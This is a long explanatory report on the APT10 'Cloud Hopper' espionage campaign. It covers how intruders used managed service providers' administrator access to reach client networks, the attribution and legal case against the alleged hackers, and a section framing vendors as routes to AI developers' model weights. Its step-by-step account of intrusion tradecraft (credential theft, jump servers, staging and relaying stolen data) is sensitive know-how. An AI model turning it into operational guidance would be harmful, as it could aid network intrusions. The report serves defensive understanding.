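# Operation Cloud Hopper and service providers as long-term routes into AI developers

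## What managed service providers do and what the campaign was

Operation Cloud Hopper was an espionage campaign of the 2010s in which hackers broke into companies that run other organisations' computer systems, then used those companies' access to enter their clients' networks and copy what they wanted. The consulting firm PwC UK and the defence company BAE Systems named the campaign and made it public in *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017), which blamed a group that the security industry calls APT10. A Reuters investigation, *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019), named eight of the companies the hackers had used this way, including Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM and Fujitsu.

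### What a managed service provider does

A managed service provider (MSP) is a firm that runs other organisations' IT under a continuing contract, mostly remotely. The legal definition in the European Union's NIS 2 Directive of 2022 (reproduced by the European Union Agency for Railways under *Managed service provider*) covers installing, managing, operating or maintaining networks, infrastructure and applications, whether on the customer's premises or remotely. It also requires "assistance or active administration", which distinguishes an MSP from a company that only sells equipment, because the MSP's staff continue to log in to the customer's systems.

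A typical client might be an industrial pump manufacturer with 3,000 employees at four sites. It doesn't want to employ a night shift to repair servers, so it contracts with an MSP to run its servers and answer its help desk. Companies usually do this to save money. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency explained in *Advanced Persistent Threat Activity Exploiting Managed Service Providers* (2018) that customers can support and expand their networks this way for less than it would cost to do the work in-house.

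The pump maker's employees soon stop noticing the arrangement. When someone in the paint shop forgets a password, a technician in another city resets it. That technician must be able to change any employee's password, and can therefore log in as any employee. Another technician installs a security update on the server that holds the engineering drawings, and needs the right to run new software on that machine. A third checks that last night's backup worked, and the account that runs the backup can read every file in it. Between them, the technicians hold administrator credentials, which are logins that can change or read almost anything on the network. The work would stop if the client took all of these powers away.

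Everyone involved treats this access as a normal part of the service. In the joint advisory *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers*, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, security agencies of five countries note that an MSP's services usually require both a trusted network connection and privileged access to customer systems. PwC and BAE Systems called the access "unfettered and direct" and noted that a provider may also keep large amounts of client data on its own machines. An intruder at the provider may therefore find some of the pump maker's files without entering the pump maker's network.

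A provider needs some elevated access to do its job, but it can end up with more than it needs. CISA advised clients to keep MSP accounts out of the highest administrator groups and to confine each account to the systems it manages. This advice implies that a provider can run a help desk without controlling the whole network. Clients often grant very broad access for convenience, since one powerful account is easier to manage than many narrow ones.

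### Why one provider opens many clients

The pump maker might be one of several hundred clients, and its MSP could not offer a low price if it built a separate team and set of tools for each. Instead, the same technicians look after many companies, often from the same machines. CISA credited MSPs with significant economies of scale for this reason, but warned that a compromise in one part of a provider's network can spread to other customers around the world.

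According to Stubbs and colleagues, HPE's managed services business had hundreds of customers, and many of the compromised machines served more than one of them. With stolen staff logins, the intruders could do almost anything that HPE's own staff could. Clients included the Swedish manufacturer SKF, the Finnish industrial group Valmet and the telecoms equipment maker Ericsson. In September 2016, Ericsson's security team traced a new wave of intruders to the company's connection with HPE.

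BAE Systems, in *APT10* (2017), described a successful global provider as a hub from which an intruder can reach many networks. FBI director Christopher Wray compared breaching a provider to stealing the master keys to an apartment complex, according to *Ghosts in the Clouds*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Barry and Volz (2019). Fox Business carried the article as *Major US companies breached, robbed, and spied on by Chinese hackers*.

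The number of clients a breached provider has is a measure of exposure, and fewer clients will have lost anything. PwC and BAE Systems wrote that a compromised MSP could lead to "potentially thousands of other victims", which was an estimate of how many networks were within reach. They also found that APT10 entered the networks of clients that fitted its interests. The Journal's reporters likewise identified hundreds of firms that had dealings with breached providers. Several of the firms they asked, including the insurer Allianz and American Airlines, said they had found no evidence of a compromise, according to the text in Fox Business. These denials prove little on their own, because a client may be unable to tell whether it was compromised.

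The connection also carries traffic both ways. CISA described intruders who used legitimate MSP logins to move from provider to client and back. The pump maker's safety therefore depends partly on the security of the provider's other clients, companies it has never heard of and has no contract with. The NSA (2022), one of the agencies behind the joint advisory, said that states and criminals are attracted to MSPs because of this trust between provider and customer.

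### The vocabulary of an intrusion

Suppose an intruder sends a convincing email to one of the MSP's technicians, who opens the attachment and unknowingly installs malicious software on a laptop. That laptop is now a *foothold*, a compromised machine or account that lets the intruder come back. A careful intruder wants several footholds because defenders will eventually find some of them.

The intruder collects passwords from the laptop and uses them to log in to other machines. This is called *lateral movement*, which means going from one compromised system to others, within a network or between connected networks. The most valuable target inside an MSP is a *jump server*, a computer through which the provider's staff connect to client systems. Stubbs and colleagues report that the Cloud Hopper intruders specifically searched for these servers. An intruder who controls the jump server can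 enter the pump maker's network by the same route the technicians use every day.

In the next stage, *exfiltration*, the intruder moves stolen data to systems he controls. In Cloud Hopper, drawings stolen from the pump maker would often have gone out through the provider instead of the pump maker's own internet connection. *Dwell time* is the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery.

Experienced teams often resist the instinct to disconnect an infected machine as soon as they discover an intruder, because an intruder who loses one foothold out of five learns that someone is watching and replaces it. The better method is *eviction*, a planned removal of all of an intruder's known footholds at the same moment. Eviction can fail if the defenders have missed a foothold. Hewlett Packard, from which HPE later split, carried out an eviction, but Stubbs and colleagues found that the attackers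 returned and that the cycle went on for at least five years.

### What "cloud" meant

In Operation Cloud Hopper, APT10 mostly exploited outsourced IT, an older and more labour-intensive service than cloud computing, in which a provider's employees log in to client systems and look after them. The campaign's name can mislead because most people now take "the cloud" to mean renting computers from a very large platform such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, while the customer's own engineers decide what runs on them.

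Journalists used "managed service provider" (MSP) and "cloud provider" loosely. The Journal's article in Fox Business refers to "cloud providers, also known as managed service providers", and Stubbs and colleagues wrote of HPE's cloud computing service. The joint advisory, in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's text, more clearly distinguishes MSPs from cloud service providers, which deliver software, platforms or infrastructure as a service, though it notes that an MSP may sell these too.

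The intruders stole the standing accounts that MSP staff use to administer their clients' servers. A company that only rents computers does not ordinarily give the platform's staff such an account.

The evidence suggests that the campaign mostly, but not exclusively, targeted managed service providers (MSPs). PwC and BAE Systems found cloud hosting firms among the victims, and the US government, in CISA's *Chinese Malicious Cyber Activity* (2018), named both MSPs and cloud service providers as targets. A company that moves its servers to a large cloud platform can still be exposed, because it may hire an MSP to administer its account there. Guidance from the US Department of Defense warns that an MSP with looser login rules than its client can bring back risks the client had already dealt with.

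### The campaign in outline

PwC UK, BAE Systems and several Western governments judge APT10 to be a China-based espionage group that has been active since at least 2009. The group is also called Stone Panda, menuPass, Red Apollo, CVNX and POTASSIUM. US prosecutors allege that its members worked with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence service. The Chinese government denies any involvement.

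It is unclear when the campaign began. Hewlett Packard found malicious code on one of its servers in 2012, and outside experts traced infections back to at least January 2010, according to Stubbs and colleagues. The infections are early evidence of intruders inside a provider, but they may not have been APT10's work, because the same reporters attribute the wider attacks to several Chinese groups. According to the text in Fox Business, intruders reached the mining company Rio Tinto through the Canadian provider CGI as far back as 2013, in what two people familiar with the matter described to the Journal as a kind of test case.

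PwC and BAE Systems were more cautious. They judged it "likely" (a probability of 51 to 75 per cent on their published scale) that APT10 was targeting MSPs from as early as 2014, and "almost certain" (more than 90 per cent) that it was doing so from 2016. The dates of 2010 and 2016 are largely compatible, because PwC and BAE Systems were dating a sustained campaign against several providers, whereas the earlier dates come from individual break-ins that investigators pieced together afterwards.

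The two firms had been helping victims since late 2016 and published their report in April 2017. It also described a second APT10 campaign, which targeted Japanese organisations directly with deceptive emails, without going through service providers. US authorities issued their own technical warnings on 27 April 2017 and 3 October 2018.

On 20 December 2018, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment charging two Chinese nationals, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with conspiracy to commit computer intrusions, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, describes two separate campaigns. Prosecutors say the campaign against MSPs began in about 2014. The other, they say, began around 2006, hit more than 45 technology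 companies and US government agencies, and included the theft of more than 100,000 Navy personnel records. These claims remain allegations. De Tomas Colatin's *Operation Cloudhopper (2017)* notes that Britain, Australia and New Zealand formally stated that APT10 acted for the Chinese government.

Prosecutors did not name the corporate victims, but journalists identified many of them in 2019. Reuters published its investigation on 26 June, drawing on interviews with 30 people and hundreds of pages of internal documents and court filings. The Journal published its own on 30 December and raised the number of breached providers to at least a dozen. Both investigations rely heavily on unnamed sources, and HPE told the Journal that any suggestion it had not fully cooperated with the authorities was "patently false".

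### Why the case bears on AI developers

A state would probably want an AI developer's model weights most. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run it. A young developer has no weights worth stealing, but outside firms already have access to its systems or data. A small company with more money than staff will hire an IT outsourcer, find people through recruiting platforms, and pay data-labeling vendors, which recruit people to write, rate or correct training data. At that stage, nobody has much reason to check these arrangements for ways a spy could use them. Cloud Hopper suggests why that could matter later. Intruders were inside Hewlett Packard for about two years before anyone noticed, and the company was still fighting them years after that. In that time, an AI developer could go from its first contracts to a model that a government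 would want. This argument is an analogy, since the known targets were chiefly companies such as manufacturers, miners and telecoms firms, and it is stronger for some vendors than for others. An outsourcer that administers the developer's servers is in the position Hewlett Packard was in. A labeling firm whose workers see only one web page of tasks may have no access that leads any further, so the argument there depends on what else the developer has connected to it.

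## How the campaign was found, attributed and measured

Kris McConkey, a senior cyber investigator at PwC in London, came across the campaign in early 2016 during a routine security audit of an international consulting firm. According to Barry and Volz, red dots on his monitors indicated a mass attack. The intruders had come in through an outside provider, which McConkey's team thought was a one-off until they saw the same pattern at other clients.

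A single break-in of this kind might be luck, since an intruder who steals a technician's password may use it to enter whatever systems it opens, but several looked deliberate. McConkey told the Journal that he realised how severe the problem could be once he had multiple cases in front of him. PwC's investigators could compare cases because they worked for several victims. Hewlett Packard and Ericsson had already been fighting intruders for some time, but each mostly saw its own part of the problem.

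They also learned that the intruders divided their work. One group, which McConkey called the "Tuesday team", came in one day to check that the stolen usernames and passwords still worked. Another group often came in a few days later to take the data. One firm later discovered that the hackers had been storing files from at least five companies on its network.

PwC and BAE Systems say their work for victims began only in late 2016, and the investigators probably needed the months after the audit to connect the cases. The two firms worked with the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to warn providers before publishing. McConkey, citing nondisclosure agreements, would not name the clients or the providers, so outsiders can examine the technical clues the firms released but not the cases behind them. The firms thought they had probably seen only a small portion of the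 group's operations.

### Clues to the group and its location

PwC and BAE Systems judged it "almost certain" that the intruders were the group already known as APT10. They were a little less sure that APT10 works from China, calling this "highly likely", which means 76 to 90 per cent on their scale. According to an appendix, the assessments are not based on statistical analysis unless otherwise stated, so this range reflects how confident the analysts felt.

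The evidence linking the campaign to APT10 comes largely from the servers that controlled the malware. Malware has to contact its operators for instructions, so its programmers write a domain name into it, and the operators point that name at whichever server they are using. *United States of America v. Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong* (2018), the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment in the case, explains how APT10 benefited from using a dynamic DNS service, which lets the owner of a domain name redirect it quickly. The group could move to a new server without altering the malware, and blocking the old server's address no longer stopped the malware from reaching its operators.

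If two domain names lead to the same IP address at about the same time, the same people may well be running both. PwC and BAE Systems traced such overlaps from the newer domains back to APT10 domains that the security company FireEye had described in 2014, and judged it highly likely that a single party was responsible for all of them. One shared address would be weak evidence, because unrelated customers of a hosting company can end up on the same server, but the two firms had thousands of indicators, and the timing also fitted. This is good evidence that APT10 was behind the new campaign, but it doesn't show which country the group works from.

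The analysts looked at when APT10's members worked. They plotted the times at which the group had registered domains since mid-2016 and found that, in the time zone eight hours ahead of Greenwich (UTC+8), the registrations matched an ordinary office day with a two-hour break at noon. They also plotted compile times. When a programmer turns source code into a runnable program, the software usually stamps the file with the time on the computer's clock. The stamps on PlugX, RedLeaves and Quasar, three programs that APT10 used to control victims' machines, showed similar hours, with some outliers.

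The third set of times came from the operators' live activity inside victims' networks. Most of it took place between midnight and 10:00 GMT, which is 08:00 to 18:00 in Beijing. US prosecutors had earlier described the same working day, including the long lunch break, in a case against another Chinese group, APT1.

All of China uses UTC+8, but so do Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines, Taiwan and Western Australia. PwC and BAE Systems therefore rated it "almost certain" that the group worked in that time zone but only "highly likely" that it worked in China.

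ChChes, a program APT10 used against Japanese organisations in late 2016, was an exception because its compile times fell outside Chinese business hours. PwC and BAE Systems suggested that the group might have been trying to confuse investigators, or that ChChes began as a developer's side project. They still concluded from other technical overlaps that APT10 was probably its only user.

The first explanation would weaken the compile times as evidence, because if APT10 could falsify the stamps on ChChes, somebody else could have falsified those on PlugX to make a different group look Chinese. The live activity is better evidence because it is much harder to fake. An impostor would have had to keep Chinese office hours for months. The mismatch in the ChChes stamps also weakens the account of the Japanese campaign, where ChChes was the characteristic tool, more than it weakens the account of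 the attacks on service providers.

PwC and BAE Systems also found APT10's targets "broadly in line" with the aims of two Chinese industrial plans. The 13th Five Year Plan, which the Chinese government released in March 2016, promised investment in areas such as new materials, aerospace and biological medicine. Made in China 2025 promoted ten manufacturing industries.

This is the weakest of their clues, because the plans cover so much of advanced industry that a spy working for almost any manufacturing country would have hit many of the same companies. APT10's targets also included retail and professional services, which are not among the ten industries. A better reason to doubt that ordinary criminals were responsible is that, as several investigators told Barry and Volz, the stolen commercial data did not appear to be for sale on the dark web, where thieves usually trade it.

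### From a location to a ministry

PwC and BAE Systems argued that APT10's targeting served China's strategic interests, but they formally judged only that the group was based in China, which does not establish that it worked for the Chinese government. In December 2018 several governments publicly linked APT10 to the Chinese government.

In the notes to the UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*, the NCSC assessed that APT10 was "almost certainly" responsible for Cloud Hopper. It also considered it "highly likely" that APT10 had an enduring relationship with the Ministry of State Security (MSS) and operated to meet the Chinese state's requirements. Ministers then judged that the MSS was responsible, citing the NCSC's assessment and "the broader context". This judgement was partly political. Britain had never before publicly blamed elements of the Chinese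 government for a cyber campaign.

The statement gives the NCSC's confidence levels but not the evidence behind them. The NCSC had also worked with PwC and BAE Systems on the case, so its agreement with them about APT10 is weaker evidence than the same finding from a separate investigation would be.

Other allies followed within a day or so. In the Australian Government's *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* (2018), ministers described APT10 as acting on behalf of the Ministry of State Security and singled out its attacks on large MSPs. According to Security Boulevard's *‘Five Eyes’ Countries Attribute APT10 Attacks to Chinese Intelligence Service* (2018), Japan's government reported continuous APT10 attacks on its private companies and academic institutions. Stubbs and colleagues report that Germany, Canada and New Zealand also backed the American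 allegations. These governments may have relied on much of the same intelligence, so more supporters do not make the attribution proportionally stronger.

### The case against Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong

American prosecutors were more specific, naming two people and an employer. They allege that Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong worked for the Huaying Haitai Science and Technology Development Company in Tianjin and "acted in association with" the ministry's Tianjin State Security Bureau. Zhu was a penetration tester, someone who breaks into computer systems to find their weaknesses. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, both men registered domains, Zhu also took part in the hacking and recruited others, and Zhang developed and tested malware. One of the online names that prosecutors attribute to Zhu, CVNX, is also BAE Systems' name for the whole group.

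The phrase "in association with" could cover a company that takes orders from an intelligence service or one that sells it stolen files. According to Barry and Volz, the allegation is that at least some of the hackers were contractors for the ministry.

The indictment's geographical evidence includes an email sent to employees of a helicopter manufacturer, with the subject line "C17 Antenna problems" and an infected Word document attached. It appeared to come from a communications company, but the real sender had logged in from an internet address in Tianjin. The email belongs to the older of the indictment's two campaigns. Prosecutors connect that campaign with the attacks on MSPs by arguing that the group used similar tools, and some of the same online facilities, throughout. They also count about 1,300 malicious domains in the MSP campaign, some of which the group registered through accounts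 dating from about 2010. They did not explain how they had traced any of this to the two men, which they were not required to do in an indictment.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York listed maximum sentences of five years for the computer intrusion conspiracy and 20 years for the wire fraud conspiracy, plus a mandatory two years for the identity theft. It also stressed that the defendants are presumed innocent. The allegations are unlikely to be tested at trial. A year later, Barry and Volz reported that both men were still at large, probably in China, which has no extradition agreement with the United States.

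The indictment named only two defendants, very few for an operation of this size. PwC and BAE Systems inferred that APT10 had separate teams for registering domains, managing servers, writing malware, running intrusions and analysing the results. Former US officials told Barry and Volz that they had hoped to name about half a dozen Chinese nationals, including some with direct ties to Chinese intelligence, and to impose sanctions on Chinese entities. The Trump administration spent months arguing over what to disclose and how the case might disrupt trade talks. The government may therefore have believed a good deal more than it was willing to allege in public. A former intelligence official also told Barry and Volz that intercepts had picked up Chinese operators celebrating their new fame.

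China rejected all the allegations. Stubbs and colleagues report that its Foreign Ministry called the charges "warrantless accusations" and said the government had never taken part in the theft of commercial secrets or supported anyone who did. City AM's *China rebuffs accusations of major cyber hacks on UK and US* reports that Beijing called the allied claims "slanderous" and urged Washington to withdraw the charges. China did not address the evidence from domains and working hours in these replies. The US Justice Department dismissed the denials as "ritualistic and bogus". There has been no trial, so neither side has had to defend its account before a judge.

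### European sanctions, 2020 to 2026

On 30 July 2020, the Council of the European Union sanctioned Zhang, Gao Qiang and Huaying Haitai for their part in Cloud Hopper, in *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1127* (2020). The Council linked Gao to APT10's control servers and said that Huaying Haitai had employed him. It did not list Zhu Hua. According to *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the measures included a travel ban and an asset freeze, and barred anyone in the EU from making funds available to those listed.

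The Council blamed no Chinese state body, so the EU's position on who directed APT10 is weaker than Britain's or Australia's. It was prepared to name a government agency when its members agreed to, since the same decision listed a unit of Russian military intelligence, by its full name and street address, for other attacks. China's mission in Brussels responded that the country was a staunch defender of cybersecurity and itself a serious victim of attacks, according to Wu, in *European Union hits Chinese ‘hackers’ with sanctions*.

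The sanctions are still in force. The member states reviewed the list in May 2026, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1078* (2026) kept all three entries but reworded the reasons. It now describes the two men as "linked to" an APT10 "umbrella" and Huaying Haitai as a company that APT10 used. The Council did not explain the change. "Umbrella" suggests something looser than a single team, which would fit the Western officials who told Stubbs and colleagues that several Chinese groups had carried out the attacks. Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027* gives the new expiry date as 18 May 2027. Those listed have until 15 January 2027 to ask for reconsideration, according to a Council notice.

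### What the victim counts measure

Published figures for the campaign range from eight to "thousands", mainly because the people counting were counting different things.

| Figure | Who counted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 14 companies | U.S. Department of Justice | Victims that prosecutors listed for the MSP campaign, as a minimum |
| At least 12 countries | U.S. Department of Justice | Where victims of the MSP campaign were located |
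| 15 countries | PwC and BAE Systems | Countries on their map of targets |
| 8 providers | Stubbs and colleagues | Breached service providers, all named |
| At least 12 providers | Barry and Volz | Breached service providers, some of them unnamed |
| More than 45 organisations | U.S. Department of Justice | Companies and US agencies in the older, separate campaign |

The 14 companies include a global financial institution, a mining company and three manufacturers. They may be only a small part of the campaign. Elsewhere in the indictment, prosecutors link the figure of 12 countries to a single MSP with offices in New York and "certain of its clients", whose industries closely match those of the 14. If most of the 14 were that provider's clients, the best-known official count mostly covers part of the damage done through one company.

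The lists of countries differ as well. Prosecutors include Germany and the United Arab Emirates, which are missing from the PwC and BAE Systems map. The map includes five countries that prosecutors leave out, including Australia and South Korea. The two lists together name 17 countries, but a country's presence on a map of targets doesn't necessarily mean that a company there lost data.

Besides HPE, IBM and Fujitsu, Stubbs and colleagues named Tata Consultancy Services, NTT Data, Dimension Data, Computer Sciences Corporation and DXC Technology. These eight names could be counted as fewer separate businesses, because HPE's services arm merged with Computer Sciences Corporation in 2017 to create DXC. Barry and Volz added CGI and the Finnish company Tieto, which brings the public names to ten and leaves at least two of their dozen unidentified.

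Nobody has produced a reliable count of the affected clients. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the intruders usually deleted the stolen files from the machines they had used to collect them, which made it hard to tell afterwards what had been taken. Some providers also did not pass warnings on to their clients, and those clients had little reason to look for a breach. Barry and Volz used data from the security company SecurityScorecard and found thousands of internet addresses still contacting APT10's network between April and mid-November 2019. One company may have hundreds of addresses, so this does not give a count of clients. It also does not show that the intruders were still active, because a forgotten infection can keep contacting a server after its operators have lost interest.

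The "more than 45" victims were those of the older campaign, which prosecutors call the Technology Theft Campaign to distinguish it from the MSP Theft Campaign against service providers. APT10 attacked those targets directly, including two NASA centres, usually through deceptive emails. They were in at least 12 US states, a figure easily confused with the 12 countries of the later campaign.

The theft of US Navy personnel records causes the most confusion. The U.S. Attorney's Office put it at the end of its account of the Technology Theft Campaign, but in the indictment prosecutors listed it separately from both campaigns and gave it no date. Press accounts often treat it as part of Cloud Hopper, and Barry and Volz mention it in the middle of their article on Cloud Hopper without referring to the older Technology Theft Campaign. Prosecutors never alleged that the hackers reached the Navy's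 computers through a service provider, so the theft should not count as an example of what that route can yield.

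## How the intruders moved from a provider into its clients

APT10 stole from companies through their service providers in six stages, which PwC and BAE Systems set out in a diagram. The intruders broke into the provider, used its access to enter clients that matched their interests, and moved through a client's systems until they found data they wanted. They then compressed the data, sent it back to the provider's network, and moved it from there to their own computers.

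The first and last stages happened on other companies' machines, so clients could see almost nothing of them. Clients had a better chance of noticing the stages in between, although the intruder looked like an authorized technician from the provider.

The Australian arm of a multinational construction services company is one victim for which the dates of these middle stages are public. In March 2017, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) heard that one of the company's computers carried malware associated with APT10. The ACSC's *Compromise of an Australian Company via their Managed Service Provider* (2023) reconstructs eight months of the intrusion, from a login through a provider in September 2016 to May 2017, when the intruder deleted evidence from the computer they had used most.

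### Breaking into the provider

According to Stubbs and colleagues, APT10 often began by emailing a provider's employees, hoping one would reveal a password or install malware. PwC and BAE Systems found that the group researched its targets and chose bait to suit them. For a target in Japanese education, it used an official document from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science's website as bait. The examples in the two firms' main report come from attacks on Japanese organisations, so the emails that fooled providers' employees may have looked different.

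One infected laptop did not necessarily give the intruders access to any client's network, because they also needed administrator credentials. According to the FBI's *Chinese APT10 intrusion activities target Government, Cloud-Computing Managed Service Providers* (2019), a warning notice to companies, they looked for these credentials once they were inside. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that they installed several kinds of malware, disguised as parts of the operating system, on providers' computers to monitor the machines and steal logins.

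The attempt could fail if the employee reported the email or if the provider required more than a password to log in. But a large provider employs thousands of people, and the intruders could email another of them the following week. The client could not see any of this, so it depended on the provider to notice the break-in and report it.

### Choosing which clients to enter

PwC and BAE Systems could only infer APT10's "targeting profile" from its victims. The FBI listed 15 areas in which the group had targets, ranging from agriculture and mining to shipping and human resources. Such a broad list is weak evidence that the intruders chose their targets carefully. Better evidence is that some intruders searched for particular terms once inside the clients' networks. Others behaved like "drunken burglars", one person told Stubbs and colleagues, getting lost in the victim's systems and apparently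 grabbing files at random. People familiar with the operation took the difference to mean that several teams of varying skill were at work.

To choose which clients to target, the intruders needed to know who the provider's clients were and which machines belonged to each. They could probably find this in the provider's own systems, since its technicians need the same information to do their jobs. A client could not tell whether the intruders had chosen it, so one that assumed it was of no interest to spies had no way to check that assumption.

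### Entering with the provider's own access

On 19 September 2016, an intruder logged in to a server at the Australian company with a support account that the company had given its MSP. The intruder connected from an internet address belonging to the MSP, using remote desktop, a standard Windows feature that lets a technician see and control the screen of a distant computer. Within 25 seconds of starting to use the server, the intruder had installed PlugX, one of APT10's remote-control programs.

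The company's records would have shown an authorised account connecting from the expected place in the usual way. But the intruder had disguised PlugX as a background program called "Corel Writing Tools Utility" and installed it on a domain controller, a server that checks passwords and controls who can log in to a Windows network. The program was out of place there because nobody writes documents on a domain controller. A defender who reviewed every new program on these servers could have caught it on the first day, but few companies would have thought to check the work of a provider they had hired to install software.

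The intruders could cross from provider to client because some computers were, in effect, part of both networks. A client's firewall has to let the provider in, and the provider's technicians often connect through a jump server. Windows keeps some login details on a computer after someone logs in, and an intruder with administrator rights can copy them. A technician's laptop may hold one person's credentials, while a jump server may hold those of every technician who has passed through it, for all the clients they look after. PwC and BAE Systems found that APT10 was especially interested in machines where the provider and a client shared credentials, and commonly used those machines to reach new parts of a network.

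CISA's *Intrusions Affecting Multiple Victims Across Multiple Sectors*, an alert the US government first issued in April 2017, says that providers should keep each client's part of their shared equipment logically isolated. Where they didn't, little more than a different password separated one client from the next, and both passwords might be on the same machine.

In most of the cases that PwC and BAE Systems saw, the stolen provider logins gave the intruders administrator or domain administrator rights. A domain administrator can control practically every computer and account in a client's Windows domain. Providers often had these rights because of the work they had agreed to do. Technicians who maintain a client's domain controllers need to log in to them, and anyone with full control of an ordinary domain controller can give themselves any other rights. Other providers had domain administrator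 rights mainly because one broad account was convenient, a practice CISA advised clients against.

The intruder could still fail to get in if the client had disabled the account between jobs, limited it to a few machines, or required a second proof of identity that the intruder did not have. After the intrusion, the ACSC recommended that the Australian company require a second proof of identity.

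### Why the traffic looked normal

A security team usually looks for known malicious programs, connections to unfamiliar addresses, and accounts doing things they have never done. An intruder who used a provider's login could avoid all three. CISA warned in the 2017 alert that such an intruder might gain full access to a network "in a way that appears legitimate to existing monitoring tools".

The intruders also relied on software that was already there, using the command-line scripts and file-copying tools that administrators use every day. CISA pointed out that clients often cannot block these tools because their own staff need them. A log might show that the provider's account had copied 400 files, but it would show the same thing if a technician were replacing a disk.

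Login times were not much help in spotting the intruders. APT10 mostly worked Chinese office hours, which in Sydney run roughly from mid-morning into the evening. In Sweden they begin in the small hours, but a client that outsources its night shift expects someone to be working then.

Cysiv (2019), a security company, wrote that defenders usually consider traffic between a client and its MSP benign. Cysiv sold monitoring services and so had a reason to stress what others miss, but the government alerts describe much the same problem. APT10 could also use this trust to hide its control traffic. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking methods, records that the group relayed this traffic to and from a victim's network through a global service provider's address. The client's firewall would then have shown its computers communicating with a known company.

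### Searching for the data

Even with a powerful login, APT10 did not know where a company kept its secrets, so it first mapped the network with ordinary Windows tools. PwC and BAE Systems saw operators connect to several machines within seconds, staying on some for as little as five seconds. Human technicians rarely work like that, so these connections offered one of the better chances to detect the intrusion, provided that the client kept records of them and someone reviewed them.

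In the Australian case, the intruder saved a list of the users, groups and computers on the company's wider global network on 8 November 2016, seven weeks after the first recorded login. The list contained no passwords. On 25 November he obtained a copy of a domain controller's database, which holds every account and its encrypted password. The ACSC judged that he could easily have decrypted the passwords.

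The September login had been to a read-only domain controller, which can check passwords but cannot change accounts. The database came from a different server, one of the few in the company where an intruder could create users or change their rights. From then on, he could have logged in as an employee through the company's own remote-access service, so closing the MSP's account would no longer have kept him out.

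In May 2017 the intruder worked mostly from a single workstation. Between 9 and 12 May, he used it to install suspicious software on two domain controllers in another country. The ACSC also found connections from the workstation to 12 other servers and workstations inside and outside Australia. The construction company's offices abroad had no part in the Australian arm's dealings with its MSP, as far as the report shows, but they shared a network with the Australian arm.

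The search sometimes failed. PwC and BAE Systems describe an operator who copied PlugX to a machine with no outbound internet access and spent more than an hour trying to connect it to his control server. When he realised it couldn't connect, he deleted the malware and all its supporting files. He could reach the machine from inside the network, but the malware needed outbound access to receive instructions directly from the server.

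The client in this episode had two chances to detect the intruder. A firewall that recorded blocked connections could have logged an hour of failed attempts from a machine that had no reason to contact the internet. The files were also on that machine's disk for at least an hour. Blocking the connections denied the intruder only one foothold, and his stolen logins still worked everywhere else.

### Packing it

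The intruders compressed the data they wanted into archives, which they often split into several parts. Compression makes a transfer faster, and if the connection breaks while a split archive is being sent, only one part has to be sent again. PwC and BAE Systems frequently found these archives in the Windows Recycle Bin, where few administrators look. US prosecutors allege that the group also encrypted its archives. Encryption keeps monitoring software from recognising the documents inside.

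This stage needed only disk space and permission to read the files, and a provider's backup account would typically already have that permission. But it left the stolen data in one place for a while. Several gigabytes of new archives in a server's Recycle Bin are suspicious, and a defender who found them before the intruders copied them out could still have stopped the theft. If the archives were encrypted, though, the defender might not have been able to tell which documents the intruders had chosen.

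### Back through the provider and out

PwC and BAE Systems saw the intruders send the archives straight to an outside address. In other cases, the two firms reported, APT10 "pushed" the data from the victim to another network it had access to, which might belong to an MSP or a different victim, and then "pulled" it from there to its own servers.

In the earlier pump maker example, the intruders move the company's engineering drawings through the provider to a server that the provider runs for a hospital group. Two days later they send the drawings from there to a control server abroad. The pump maker's firewall records a large transfer to its own provider, much like the nightly backups. The hospital's firewall records a large transfer to an unknown address, but the hospital's staff investigate and find none of their own files missing. Each organization has only half of the evidence, and the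 hospital may not know that the pump maker exists.

At least one real company was in the hospital's position and found other companies' stolen files on its network. Prosecutors allege that the group generally worked this way during the campaign, using stolen credentials to move one client's data onto computers belonging to the MSP or its other clients before taking it away. PwC and BAE Systems thought this made the theft much harder to trace. It also means that investigators who find a company's computers sending data to APT10 cannot assume that the data belonged to that company.

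The detour required a second compromised network with enough storage space. It also risked exposing several thefts at once, because a defender who found the store before the intruders emptied it would have had evidence about every company whose files were in it.

In the last step, the group has to send the data to a computer it controls, and the provider is often best placed to notice. According to Stubbs and colleagues, investigators found in 2015 that at least four machines HP ran for Sabre, which handles hotel and airline bookings, were sending large amounts of data to an external server. For this reason, CISA advised providers to look for unusual changes in their traffic volume. Outsiders could sometimes see the receiving end as well, and in 2015 the FBI warned HPE that infected computers were communicating with an external server.

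### Disposable and long-term malware

PwC and BAE Systems' *Operation Cloud Hopper Technical Annex* (2017) divides the group's malware into two kinds. "Tactical" malware, such as EvilGrab, ChChes and RedLeaves, is light and disposable. It often arrives by email, and the operators use it to find out what sort of machine they have reached and to move on to a more important one. "Sustained" malware, such as Poison Ivy, PlugX and Quasar, has many more functions, and the operators install it on important machines that they expect to need for a long time.

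Spies have good reason to use different malware for phishing emails and for long-term access. Malware emailed to strangers will eventually reach a security company, which will update its products to recognise it. Spies who email their best program may therefore lose it on every network where they have installed it. PlugX suits long-term use because, as CISA explained, operators can add or remove functions while it runs. A machine first used for surveillance can later become a relay without a new installation.

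Some of this malware left little evidence on disk. The FBI said RedLeaves ran largely in a computer's memory, although early versions might leave files on the disk. CISA knew of cases where investigators found malware only in memory. Switching off a computer erases its memory, which is presumably why the FBI told victims to copy the memory of affected machines as well as the disks.

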